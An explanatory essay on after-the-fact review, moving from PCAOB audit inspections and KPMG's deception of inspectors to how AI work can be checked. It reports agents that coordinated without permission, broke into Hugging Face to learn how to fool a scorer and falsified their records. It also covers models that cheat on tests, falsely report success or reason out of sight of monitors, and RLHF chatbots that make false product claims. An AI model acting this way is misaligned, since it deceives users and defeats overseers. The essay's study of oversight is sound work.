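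Audit firms often do the missing work after an inspection, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover an error serious enough that the company has to restate its accounts. The CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) gives the auditing profession's view that deficiencies rarely lead to restatements. Inspectors reviewed 312 audits by the six largest US firms in 2025 and found Part I.A deficiencies in 39, but only one of the 312 led to a restatement.

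This is reassuring about the accounts but is little evidence about the quality of the audits. If 2% of companies had seriously wrong accounts, we would expect to find about one such company among 39, even if the auditors had done no work. The firm that made the mistake also does much of the follow-up, and it has little desire to find that its opinion was wrong.

### The fall from 26% to 8%

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, are the auditors of companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Their combined Part I.A rate was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The table shows each firm's results, mostly from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

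| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 20 of 256 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |

Kramer considers the last drop too steep to reflect better auditing alone. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the combined rate would have been 17% in 2025, or 14% if the trend is measured from 2023. Kramer puts the odds that chance produced the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Progress also accelerated as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement, but nothing similar for this one.

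The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. The trend lines are weak evidence because they cover only two or three years. According to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), the combined rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, and it rose by ten points in a single year before it began to fall, which makes a 12-point drop less extraordinary.

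Kramer's suspicion also rests on what has happened to the PCAOB. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%.

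The dates of the reports are odd too. All four Big Four reports on the 2024 inspections carried the same date. For the 2025 inspections, the Deloitte and KPMG reports were ready on May 21, PwC's on June 12 and EY's on July 22. Kramer suggests that firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, or the SEC to overrule it, but concedes that the whole theory rests on one speculation after another. SEC involvement seems less likely, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report during such a review and none appeared. It is still possible in general, since the PCAOB (2026) updated another inspection report this year after an SEC decision.

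The firms say they invested in quality. EY attributes its result, its best ever, to $1 billion spent on technology and staff, including wider use of AI. Deloitte also mentions AI. The PCAOB's staff gave more ordinary reasons for the 2024 improvement, such as more in-person work, better training of junior staff and closer supervision. These changes could well have continued to help in 2025, but no outsider has measured how much they helped.

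The timing partly supports the firms. Ho and Flook note that preliminary findings had already pointed to better results in 2025, and the new board members took office only in February 2026. A more lenient board could have made the final figures look better, but it probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, but inspectors still found serious deficiencies in a third of their audits, so they had evidently not stopped looking for problems. This doesn't fully answer Kramer, who suspects that the largest and most politically influential firms in particular get favourable treatment.

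Results abroad make the US figures look more unusual. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, covering firms that belong to the six largest international networks. In the 2025 survey, regulators reported problems in 35% of the audits they inspected, compared with 34% a year earlier and 26% in 2022. If the networks had found a much better way to audit, results might have improved in other countries too. But regulators choose audits and define findings differently, and a US firm's spending doesn't necessarily help its foreign partners.

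On balance, the published figures suggest that audits did improve, though by an uncertain amount. Kramer suggests that audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit, ask their auditor which findings disappeared between the draft and the final report. The firms are free to answer. The PCAOB could also have a second team inspect a random sample of the same files without knowing the first team's findings. If the second team found far more deficiencies, the fall to 8% would be hard to attribute to better auditing.

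Even without such doubts, these rates are a rough guide to a firm's work. The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the audits it selects are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between years or firms. The randomly selected audits are a better guide to ordinary work. Across all inspected firms, PCAOB staff expected about 19% of the random selections to have a Part I.A deficiency in 2024, compared with 37% of the audits chosen for risk. In 2023 the figures were 39% and 40%.

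### Whether inspections improve audits

A falling deficiency rate doesn't prove that inspections caused the improvement. All US firms that audit listed companies face inspection, so researchers have had to look for other comparisons.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors, but some governments did not allow it. The auditors it could inspect more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, which makes it more plausible that inspection caused the differences.

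One of these measures, warnings about the client's survival, is questionable. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, found that audits with such a warning were more likely to have Part I findings. Auditors may issue these warnings partly to protect themselves, so more warnings need not mean better audits. Lamoreaux's other two measures don't have this problem.

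*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compares US audit firms by how severely inspectors had criticised them. It covers audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve each entry. An auditor who finds a serious weakness in these controls must issue an "adverse" opinion. The SEC had worried that auditors were missing such weaknesses, and from 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to pay more attention to them.

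Firms that received more criticism later issued more adverse opinions. In DeFond and Lennox's 2015 draft, the predicted probability of an adverse opinion increased from 2.0% to 5.2% when a firm's deficiency rate rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

The additional adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts were wrong, which suggests that auditors had become better at finding problems, rather than simply more pessimistic to avoid criticism. Fees also rose at the firms the PCAOB inspects yearly, as one would expect if the auditors were doing more work.

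*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia, 2018) uses confidential PCAOB data on inspections from 2003 to 2013, including the names of the inspected clients and, for the eight largest firms, the hours that audit teams worked from 2008 on. In the year after a Part I finding, hours on the same client's audit rose by 9% relative to uninspected audits, and partners' hours rose by 20%. Two years later, these clients restated their accounts less often. Auditors also worked longer on other clients if their office or partner had received a finding.

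When an audit passed inspection, however, as about 72% did, its quality fell the next year, and the team had cut its hours by the year after that. Teams may have relaxed because the PCAOB was less likely to inspect the same audit again soon, or because they concluded that they had been doing more than necessary. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients expected better work.

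Some of this may be ordinary fluctuation, since unusually bad or good results tend to move back towards the average. But that doesn't explain the extra hours on other clients' audits well. Aobdia thinks inspections have a positive effect overall and recommends more random selection, so that a team that has just passed can't relax.

Investors seem to have noticed a difference too. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) studied how share prices respond when a company's profits differ from analysts' forecasts, because investors should react more strongly if they trust the figures. Inspections began at different times for different auditors, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors were already subject to inspection with those whose auditors were not yet.

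In their 2019 revision, the researchers found that the share prices of large auditors' clients responded almost 20% more strongly to profit surprises after inspections began. A surprise that would previously have moved a share price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%. They found a similar pattern among small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years. That spread helps separate the effect of inspections from the effects of the many other accounting rules Congress changed at about the time the large firms' inspections began. The findings show that investors trusted the accounts more, but not that the accounts had become more accurate, and the researchers did not weigh the benefits of inspections against the costs.

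Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that auditors respond to inspection and that at least some audits get better. Their methods have different weaknesses, but their results broadly agree. Some of the researchers had worked for or advised the PCAOB. This gave Aobdia access to data that outsiders could not have used, but it also makes fully independent replication difficult.

### How KPMG misled its inspectors

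Inspection works best when the inspected files are typical of the rest, but auditors have a reason to make those files better. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied the large firms' own internal inspections, which staff can often predict. Teams worked harder on the audits that their firm later selected, then returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating. The rating therefore overstates the quality of the team's usual work, even though working harder isn't dishonest.

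KPMG's US firm went much further. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Other PCAOB staff leaked more lists over the next two years. In 2016, senior people at KPMG had teams go back over listed audits so that inspectors would find fewer deficiencies. KPMG had already signed the opinions on these audits but could still complete the files. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner who had learned of a leak reported it. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and because its auditors cheated on training exams.

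The scheme had limited consequences for KPMG's relationships with its clients. Companies whose audits it had compromised became more likely to leave KPMG over the next two years, but other clients did not, and KPMG's audit fees did not measurably change.

KPMG's UK firm deceived inspectors about two audits. The construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after KPMG approved its 2016 accounts. When the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, inspected that audit, members of the audit team created minutes of meetings and presented them as part of the original file. KPMG staff also gave inspectors false information about the audit of another client, Regenersis. The firm discovered and reported the misconduct, and the regulator fined the firm £14.4 million in 2022.

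In both countries, the deception became known because people inside the firm reported it. Inspectors who read a well-prepared false file may have no reason to doubt it, so other firms could have done the same without being caught.

Regulators can make this harder. US auditors used to have 45 days after issuing an opinion to assemble the final file, and the PCAOB is reducing that to 14, partly to leave less time for improper changes. An automatic record of every edit, kept where the audit team can't alter it, would help more against invented minutes. Neither measure prevents leaks from the regulator, but a leaked list would be much less useful to firms if they could no longer change the listed files.

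### Documentation and judgement

Auditors have long complained that inspectors penalise them for poor paperwork or for reasonable differences of opinion. An experienced auditor may talk at length with the client's engineers and rightly conclude that a valuation is sound. If the file contains only a sentence about that conversation, an inspector can't tell this auditor from one who never spoke to the engineers.

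The PCAOB replies that it bases findings only on missing evidence and doesn't object to reasonable judgements. If the auditor didn't record a test, inspectors consider other persuasive evidence that it took place, but the auditor's word alone is not enough. This rule will sometimes be unfair to an honest auditor, but without it any auditor could claim afterwards to have done the missing work.

The research contradicts the claim that inspection findings concern only paperwork. Partners worked substantially more hours after a finding, according to Kellogg Insight, though junior staff could have filled in missing notes. The auditors in DeFond and Lennox's study also detected more weak controls, which better notes alone would not have led them to do.

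However, inspectors focus much more on whether auditors gathered evidence than on what they concluded from it. In DeFond and Lennox's draft, inspectors found inadequate testing of controls in 17% of the audits they reviewed and inadequate assessment of a known weakness in only 2%. They never criticised a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion. One advantage is that firms could not improve their inspection results just by issuing more adverse opinions. But an auditor who collects all the required evidence and draws a poor conclusion from it has a good chance of passing inspection.

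The pass mark can also distort how auditors spend their time. An auditor with one hour left could complete the record of a routine test or think about why a client's profits are growing faster than its competitors'. Completing the record is more likely to prevent an inspection finding, even though thinking about the profits may be more likely to uncover a fraud. Nobody has measured how often auditors make the worse choice, but the decline in quality after a pass suggests that some aim for the inspectors' minimum.

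The PCAOB's new board plans to examine each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Some evidence supports looking at the whole firm, since Aobdia found that quality improved most where inspectors had criticised both a particular audit and the firm's quality control. But inspectors can learn even less about an auditor's judgement from a firm's written policies than from the working papers. They would still have to read a fair number of individual files, including some chosen at random, to find out whether anyone follows the policies.

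## Finding which AI work can still be judged afterwards

Inspectors can learn something from an audit file because they know how auditors work, and a court can learn something from a patient's injury because it can examine the injury. AI work may give a reviewer both kinds of evidence, only one, or neither. A reviewer can find out which by asking whether the result can be seen soon and safely, and whether someone competent can reconstruct how the AI reached it.

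A result shows soon enough if people can still change how they use the system, and safely if they can tolerate the consequences of finding out this way that the work was wrong. A reviewer can reconstruct the work if they can check each important step from the records, given enough time and the right tools. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | A reviewer can reconstruct the work | A reviewer cannot reconstruct it |
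|---|---|---|
| **The result shows soon and safely** | A repair to a faulty invoicing program | A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand from patterns nobody can explain |
| **The result comes late or is unsafe to obtain** | Load calculations for a bridge that should stand for a century | Advice on schools that takes 20 years to prove right or wrong and rests on an unexplained overall judgment |

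The invoicing program is the easiest to judge, because a programmer can read the changed lines and run them on last month's invoices. A grid operator can judge the electricity forecast only by its results, but gets 365 of them a year. If the AI misses by 2% on average and the old method missed by 3%, the operator has good reason to switch, though that record is little guide to how the AI would do in a cold spell unlike any before it. The bridge design should be checked before the bridge can collapse, and a second engineer can do that by redoing the calculations. The schools advice can't be checked either by its results or by redoing the work.

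Most jobs have parts that belong in different cells, and a part can move from one cell to another. For example, better records or a new checking tool may let a reviewer reconstruct something that could not be reconstructed before.

### Proofs that no human had found

In mathematics, people can sometimes check work that no human could have produced. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999.

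The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Someone writes down a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. Each condition names three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value it asks for. The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies the whole list. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods need fewer, but the hypothesis said that there is a limit: for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(c × n) steps. Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm needs

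2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a fixed number. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below c × n however small c is.

The announcement came with a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Two days later, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity, and that Anthropic had released its own paper. Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third specialist had agreed to study OpenAI's proof. Fortnow had not checked it himself but considered the hypothesis refuted.

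To use Lean, an author writes every definition and step in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reviewer then doesn't have to follow the argument, but someone still has to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider reads the formal statement and confirms that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

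Szeider also worked out that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The paper had left this out. The theorem is true and matters a great deal to theorists, but nobody will solve a practical problem faster with the algorithm. Lean can't reveal that, because it checks only whether the theorem follows.

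Checking a proof also differs from understanding it. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) recalls how Fortnow, as a student in 1985, spent many hours verifying every step of a handwritten proof. His supervisor then asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that an AI proof that went beyond his own 2016 theorem was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but he needed time to digest it. Knowing that a proof is correct is enough to accept the result, but judging whether the method will work on the next problem requires understanding the proof.

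Human experts can sometimes reach that understanding even when the idea is unfamiliar to them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin wrote that no human had found it obvious why the model's key step works. Outside mathematicians still examined the argument and wrote a companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

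Volume may be a bigger obstacle than novelty. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counted 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in one night. If one specialist needed a week for each, reading them all would take almost 14 years. Lean removes most of this work, but only for results that someone has translated into its language. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff take responsibility for the correctness of arguments that their system generated.

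Mathematicians also agree on what counts as a proof, but nobody has defined good advice or a safe AI system formally enough for a program like Lean to check for either.

### Reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did

Where no formal check exists, a reviewer may still be able to work out what an AI did and why. The most ambitious attempt so far followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on cybersecurity problems, and many of the agents worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

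METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on a message board they had created without permission, and on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. The transcripts included the agents' "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

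They tested how complete these records were by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The records captured only a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had gaps. Few hospital reviewers could estimate how much is missing from their files.

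The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They dated the first messages to July 8 and the start of the attack to July 11. They also found that many agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and had looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Investigators who saw only the agents' actions would have had trouble telling these motives apart.

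A root cause analysis would count the impossible tasks among the conditions that allowed the incident. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the programs the agents had to attack could not be beaten in the intended way. A developer can fix this problem without deciding how much blame an AI deserves.

Agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were obvious trials, but a more skilful falsification might have escaped notice, as KPMG's invented minutes might have if nobody inside the firm had spoken up. METR also couldn't study the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

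The records were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One missed a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that the analysts had lied but could not rule it out.

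METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill in a way that the PCAOB doesn't depend on an audit firm's. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, agreed the seven questions and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says its report notes every important removal. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern, although answering those questions would probably do most to prevent a repetition. METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder.

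Future investigators may also have less to read, because models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the figure was six minutes.

### Results that are unsafe to obtain

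Hugging Face survived the attack, and the investigators could study it afterwards. Some questions about AI can't be answered with so little damage. The most direct way to learn whether a system would misuse control of a power grid is to give it that control, which could leave a city without electricity. Developers therefore use simulations and weaker models, and have to judge how well the results apply to the real case.

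A test can cause the harm it was supposed to predict. AISI gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work. The precautions seem sensible, but while restricting an agent's internet access makes it safer to test, we learn less from the test about what the agent would do with free access.

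### When experience would correct an error too late

Bowkis and colleagues apply this problem to AI safety research. Some developers plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next, more capable AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research.

They start with the estimate the research has to deliver, the probability that the new system is pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can measure this directly. Researchers can measure, for instance, whether the system is honest in a staged test, but they then have to judge what the result implies about its behaviour after release. That judgement is a hard-to-supervise task with no clear criteria of success, and the whole safety assessment depends on it.

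Training then makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If the developer trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, it learns to avoid those 80. The reviewers now find nothing wrong, but the agent still makes the other 20. Auditors who do only the minimum that inspectors require create a milder form of this problem. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. And the agents may produce more work than anyone can read carefully.

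The evidence for this step is suggestive. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that trained models can present failure as success. But the testers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many subtler errors reviewers miss.

The next premise is that the pieces of evidence are correlated. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only two to one, and the chance of danger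 is 33%. A developer who wrongly treats the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the chance of danger by a factor of more than 300, even if each paper is correct on its own terms. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and the reviewers may share them too.

The last premise is that a catastrophe may be the only experience that corrects a mistaken safety assessment. Nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but the mistake hurt nobody before an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to do safety research reliably the first time.

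In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, which often differs from what they want. It is easier to measure whether an adviser persuaded someone than whether the advice was true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. He also described a slow decline in which the measures keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to notice what is going wrong. Courts and review committees would find this even harder to deal with than a sudden disaster, because no single event would prompt them to look.

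The premise about catastrophe is the most open to doubt. A mistaken assessment need not lead straight to disaster, and the attack on Hugging Face exposed a serious problem while people could still respond. Smaller failures like this could give developers the experience that Bowkis and colleagues say developers lack. But the agents in that attack wrote out their plans in language that investigators could mostly read, and it would be unwise to count on a more capable system doing the same.

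### How much experiments and proofs can cover

A year before Bowkis and colleagues published their argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more hopeful answer to the same problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. For some research, they only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics, they can run an experiment or check a proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can do little more than think about it, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

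Carlsmith thinks a lot of safety research is normal science. An ordinary experiment can show, for example, whether a new training method makes a model lie less often in a given test. AI agents could do a huge amount of this work under fairly reliable supervision, and some of it could improve the methods for judging the rest. Researchers could train a model only on questions that laypeople can grade, then test whether it stays honest on questions that only specialists can grade. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, so they and Carlsmith agree on much of what to do next.

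They differ on how much of the problem this would solve. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an experiment with a clear numerical result depends on judgments about which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did. A model may pass 1,000 test scenarios, but the scenario that matters may not be among them. Carlsmith accepts that failure is plausible. He doubts, for instance, that AI assistance would enable untrained workers to judge new research in string theory. He takes some comfort in companies' need to solve the same problem to automate other kinds of work, though he worries that they might solve it too late.

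Carlsmith's plan would probably leave much less work unchecked, but someone would still have to judge whether the model treats questions with known answers and questions without them alike. Experiments on the first kind support conclusions about the second only if it does. That judgment is itself hard to supervise, at least until someone understands much better how models generalise.

### A policy recommendation with a 20-year horizon

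Suppose an AI advises a government to spend $1 billion a year on smaller primary school classes and predicts that today's ten-year-olds will earn 3% more at age 30 as a result.

Reviewers can check much of this immediately by rerunning the calculations and checking whether the studies the AI cites exist and support its claims. The government can also choose 200 schools at random, reduce class sizes in 100 of them and compare test scores after two years. This is the kind of feedback Carlsmith has in mind, and it would expose many bad recommendations for a small part of the cost of carrying them out.

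But test scores are a proxy for earnings, just as regular heartbeats were a proxy for survival in the trial that misled heart doctors. The pilot also can't show what happens when the whole country must hire thousands of extra teachers at once, or which skills employers will pay for in 20 years. Carlsmith puts futurism and some political debate among the conceptual fields. The AI's prediction depends on these questions, so his methods cover the parts of the recommendation but not its conclusion.

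Most of Bowkis and colleagues' premises apply here too. An AI that has learned to please its readers will make the case sound convincing, and a minister who consults ten copies of the same model doesn't get ten independent opinions. Their final premise doesn't apply, because if smaller classes turn out to be a waste, the government has lost money and can reverse the policy. It can even learn why by following the pupils from both groups of schools until they are 30, since the comparison shows what would have happened otherwise.

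But this takes too long for us to learn much about the adviser. If the AI made one such recommendation a year, the result of the twentieth would arrive almost 40 years after the first recommendation. Even if 14 of the 20 turned out well, the record would not be conclusive, because an adviser who tossed a coin each time would have a 6% chance of doing at least as well. The developer would have replaced the model decades earlier, which also makes it hard to train models on how their recommendations turn out.

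Policies that a government can't reverse are worse. Suppose the AI recommended releasing mosquitoes with a modified gene that spreads by itself through the wild population. A field trial could start the spread it was supposed to assess, and a mistake might be permanent. Bowkis and colleagues' full argument would then apply, and the government would have to judge the advice before acting on it.

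## Training AI on outcomes instead of first impressions

A government that follows an AI's advice on class sizes may wait 20 years to learn whether the advice was good, while someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice finds out within days. But developers who use RLHF usually collect the user's rating even earlier, at the end of the conversation. At that point users can rate only how well they expect the advice to turn out, and their expectations depend partly on what the chatbot has just told them.

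### What the shopper expects and what the shopper gets

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues call the benefit a user expects after the conversation the foresight value:

V→(z) = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and s is the true state of the world, such as what a television can really do. U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect in state s, given how they will now act. The foresight value is the average of U(s, z) over the possible states, weighted by b(s | z), the probability the user gives each state. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value by giving good advice or by making the user too optimistic.

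The hindsight value takes the probabilities from somewhere else:

V←(z) = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

P comes from a world model, an AI model that predicts what will happen. The information it uses, w, leaves out the conversation, so the chatbot's claims no longer affect the estimate of what the purchase is worth, though they still affect what the user buys.

One simulated shopper in the study wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the televisions' details. Televisions A and C had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B cost $1,010 but had no stated resolution. After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot claimed that B had 8K, and the shopper chose it. When trained with hindsight instead, the chatbot correctly recommended C.

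Suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to this shopper and any other television $500, and B turns out not to have 8K.

| | Chatbot claims B has 8K | Chatbot recommends C |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the shopper expects | $990 | $562 |
| Gain the shopper gets | −$510 | $562 |

If the shopper's rating follows the expected gain, it rewards the false claim when given immediately, but the honest recommendation when given after the shopper has learned B's resolution.

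### How hindsight simulation works

Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice in order to train a chatbot would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the whole process:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement consults two versions of a shop's chatbot.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of three items or nothing.
3. The world model reveals the result, such as whether the item meets the requirement.
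4. The customer, who now knows the result, says which service was better.
5. The developer trains the chatbot to give more answers of the preferred kind.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the simulated customer and the world model. The chatbots were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and used two common training methods: PPO, which first builds a reward model, and DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons.

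They scored the customer's true utility from −1 to 1. An item without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable item's score is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so for the 8K shopper, C would score 1 and A would score 0.77. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to the same scale.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
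|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers who consulted a chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight made the advice useful on average, though its score of 0.18 was still far from perfect. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern.

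The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, consulted one version and rated it. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and they could return it. Finally, all participants rated the version again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
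| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they didn't show that one chatbot's advice was much worse. This is good evidence against relying on immediate ratings for this kind of advice. But the participants were shopping for assigned items, they read answers the researchers had generated in advance, and none of them suffered the consequences of a bad purchase.

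A follow-up study shows what the model had learned from the immediate ratings. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B about a product feature in 3,600 scenarios, divided equally among the three cases below.

| What the model knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
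| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, 73% of the model's claims that a product had the feature were supported by the information available to it. Afterwards only 39% were, barely more than the 33% that would result from claiming the feature every time. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it could still largely distinguish these products from the others but no longer reflected the difference in its claims.

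### When a simulated outcome is good enough

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the world model makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't influence those mistakes and so training doesn't reward it for distorting them. In one test, they used the chatbot's own base model as the world model. It predicted outcomes less accurately, but true utility under PPO was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large world model.

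This argument is incomplete because a chatbot can also benefit from a world model's mistakes by steering the user towards an option that the model overrates, even though it can't change the model's prediction. Suppose a world model correctly predicts that one school policy will raise earnings by 3%, but wrongly predicts 4% for a useless one. Training would then reward the chatbot for recommending the useless policy. A chatbot has little opportunity to do this in shopping because the simulation includes a list of each product's features, but nobody has such a list for the effects of a school policy.

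AI agents learn to exploit simulators. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent that practised customer service tasks with a simulated customer. The agent's training scores rose faster when the customer's replies were very predictable. But when a different model played the customer, the agent's performance on retail tasks peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply. Training with a more varied customer avoided this decline. Using varied simulators is a sensible precaution, but it can't remove a mistake they all share.

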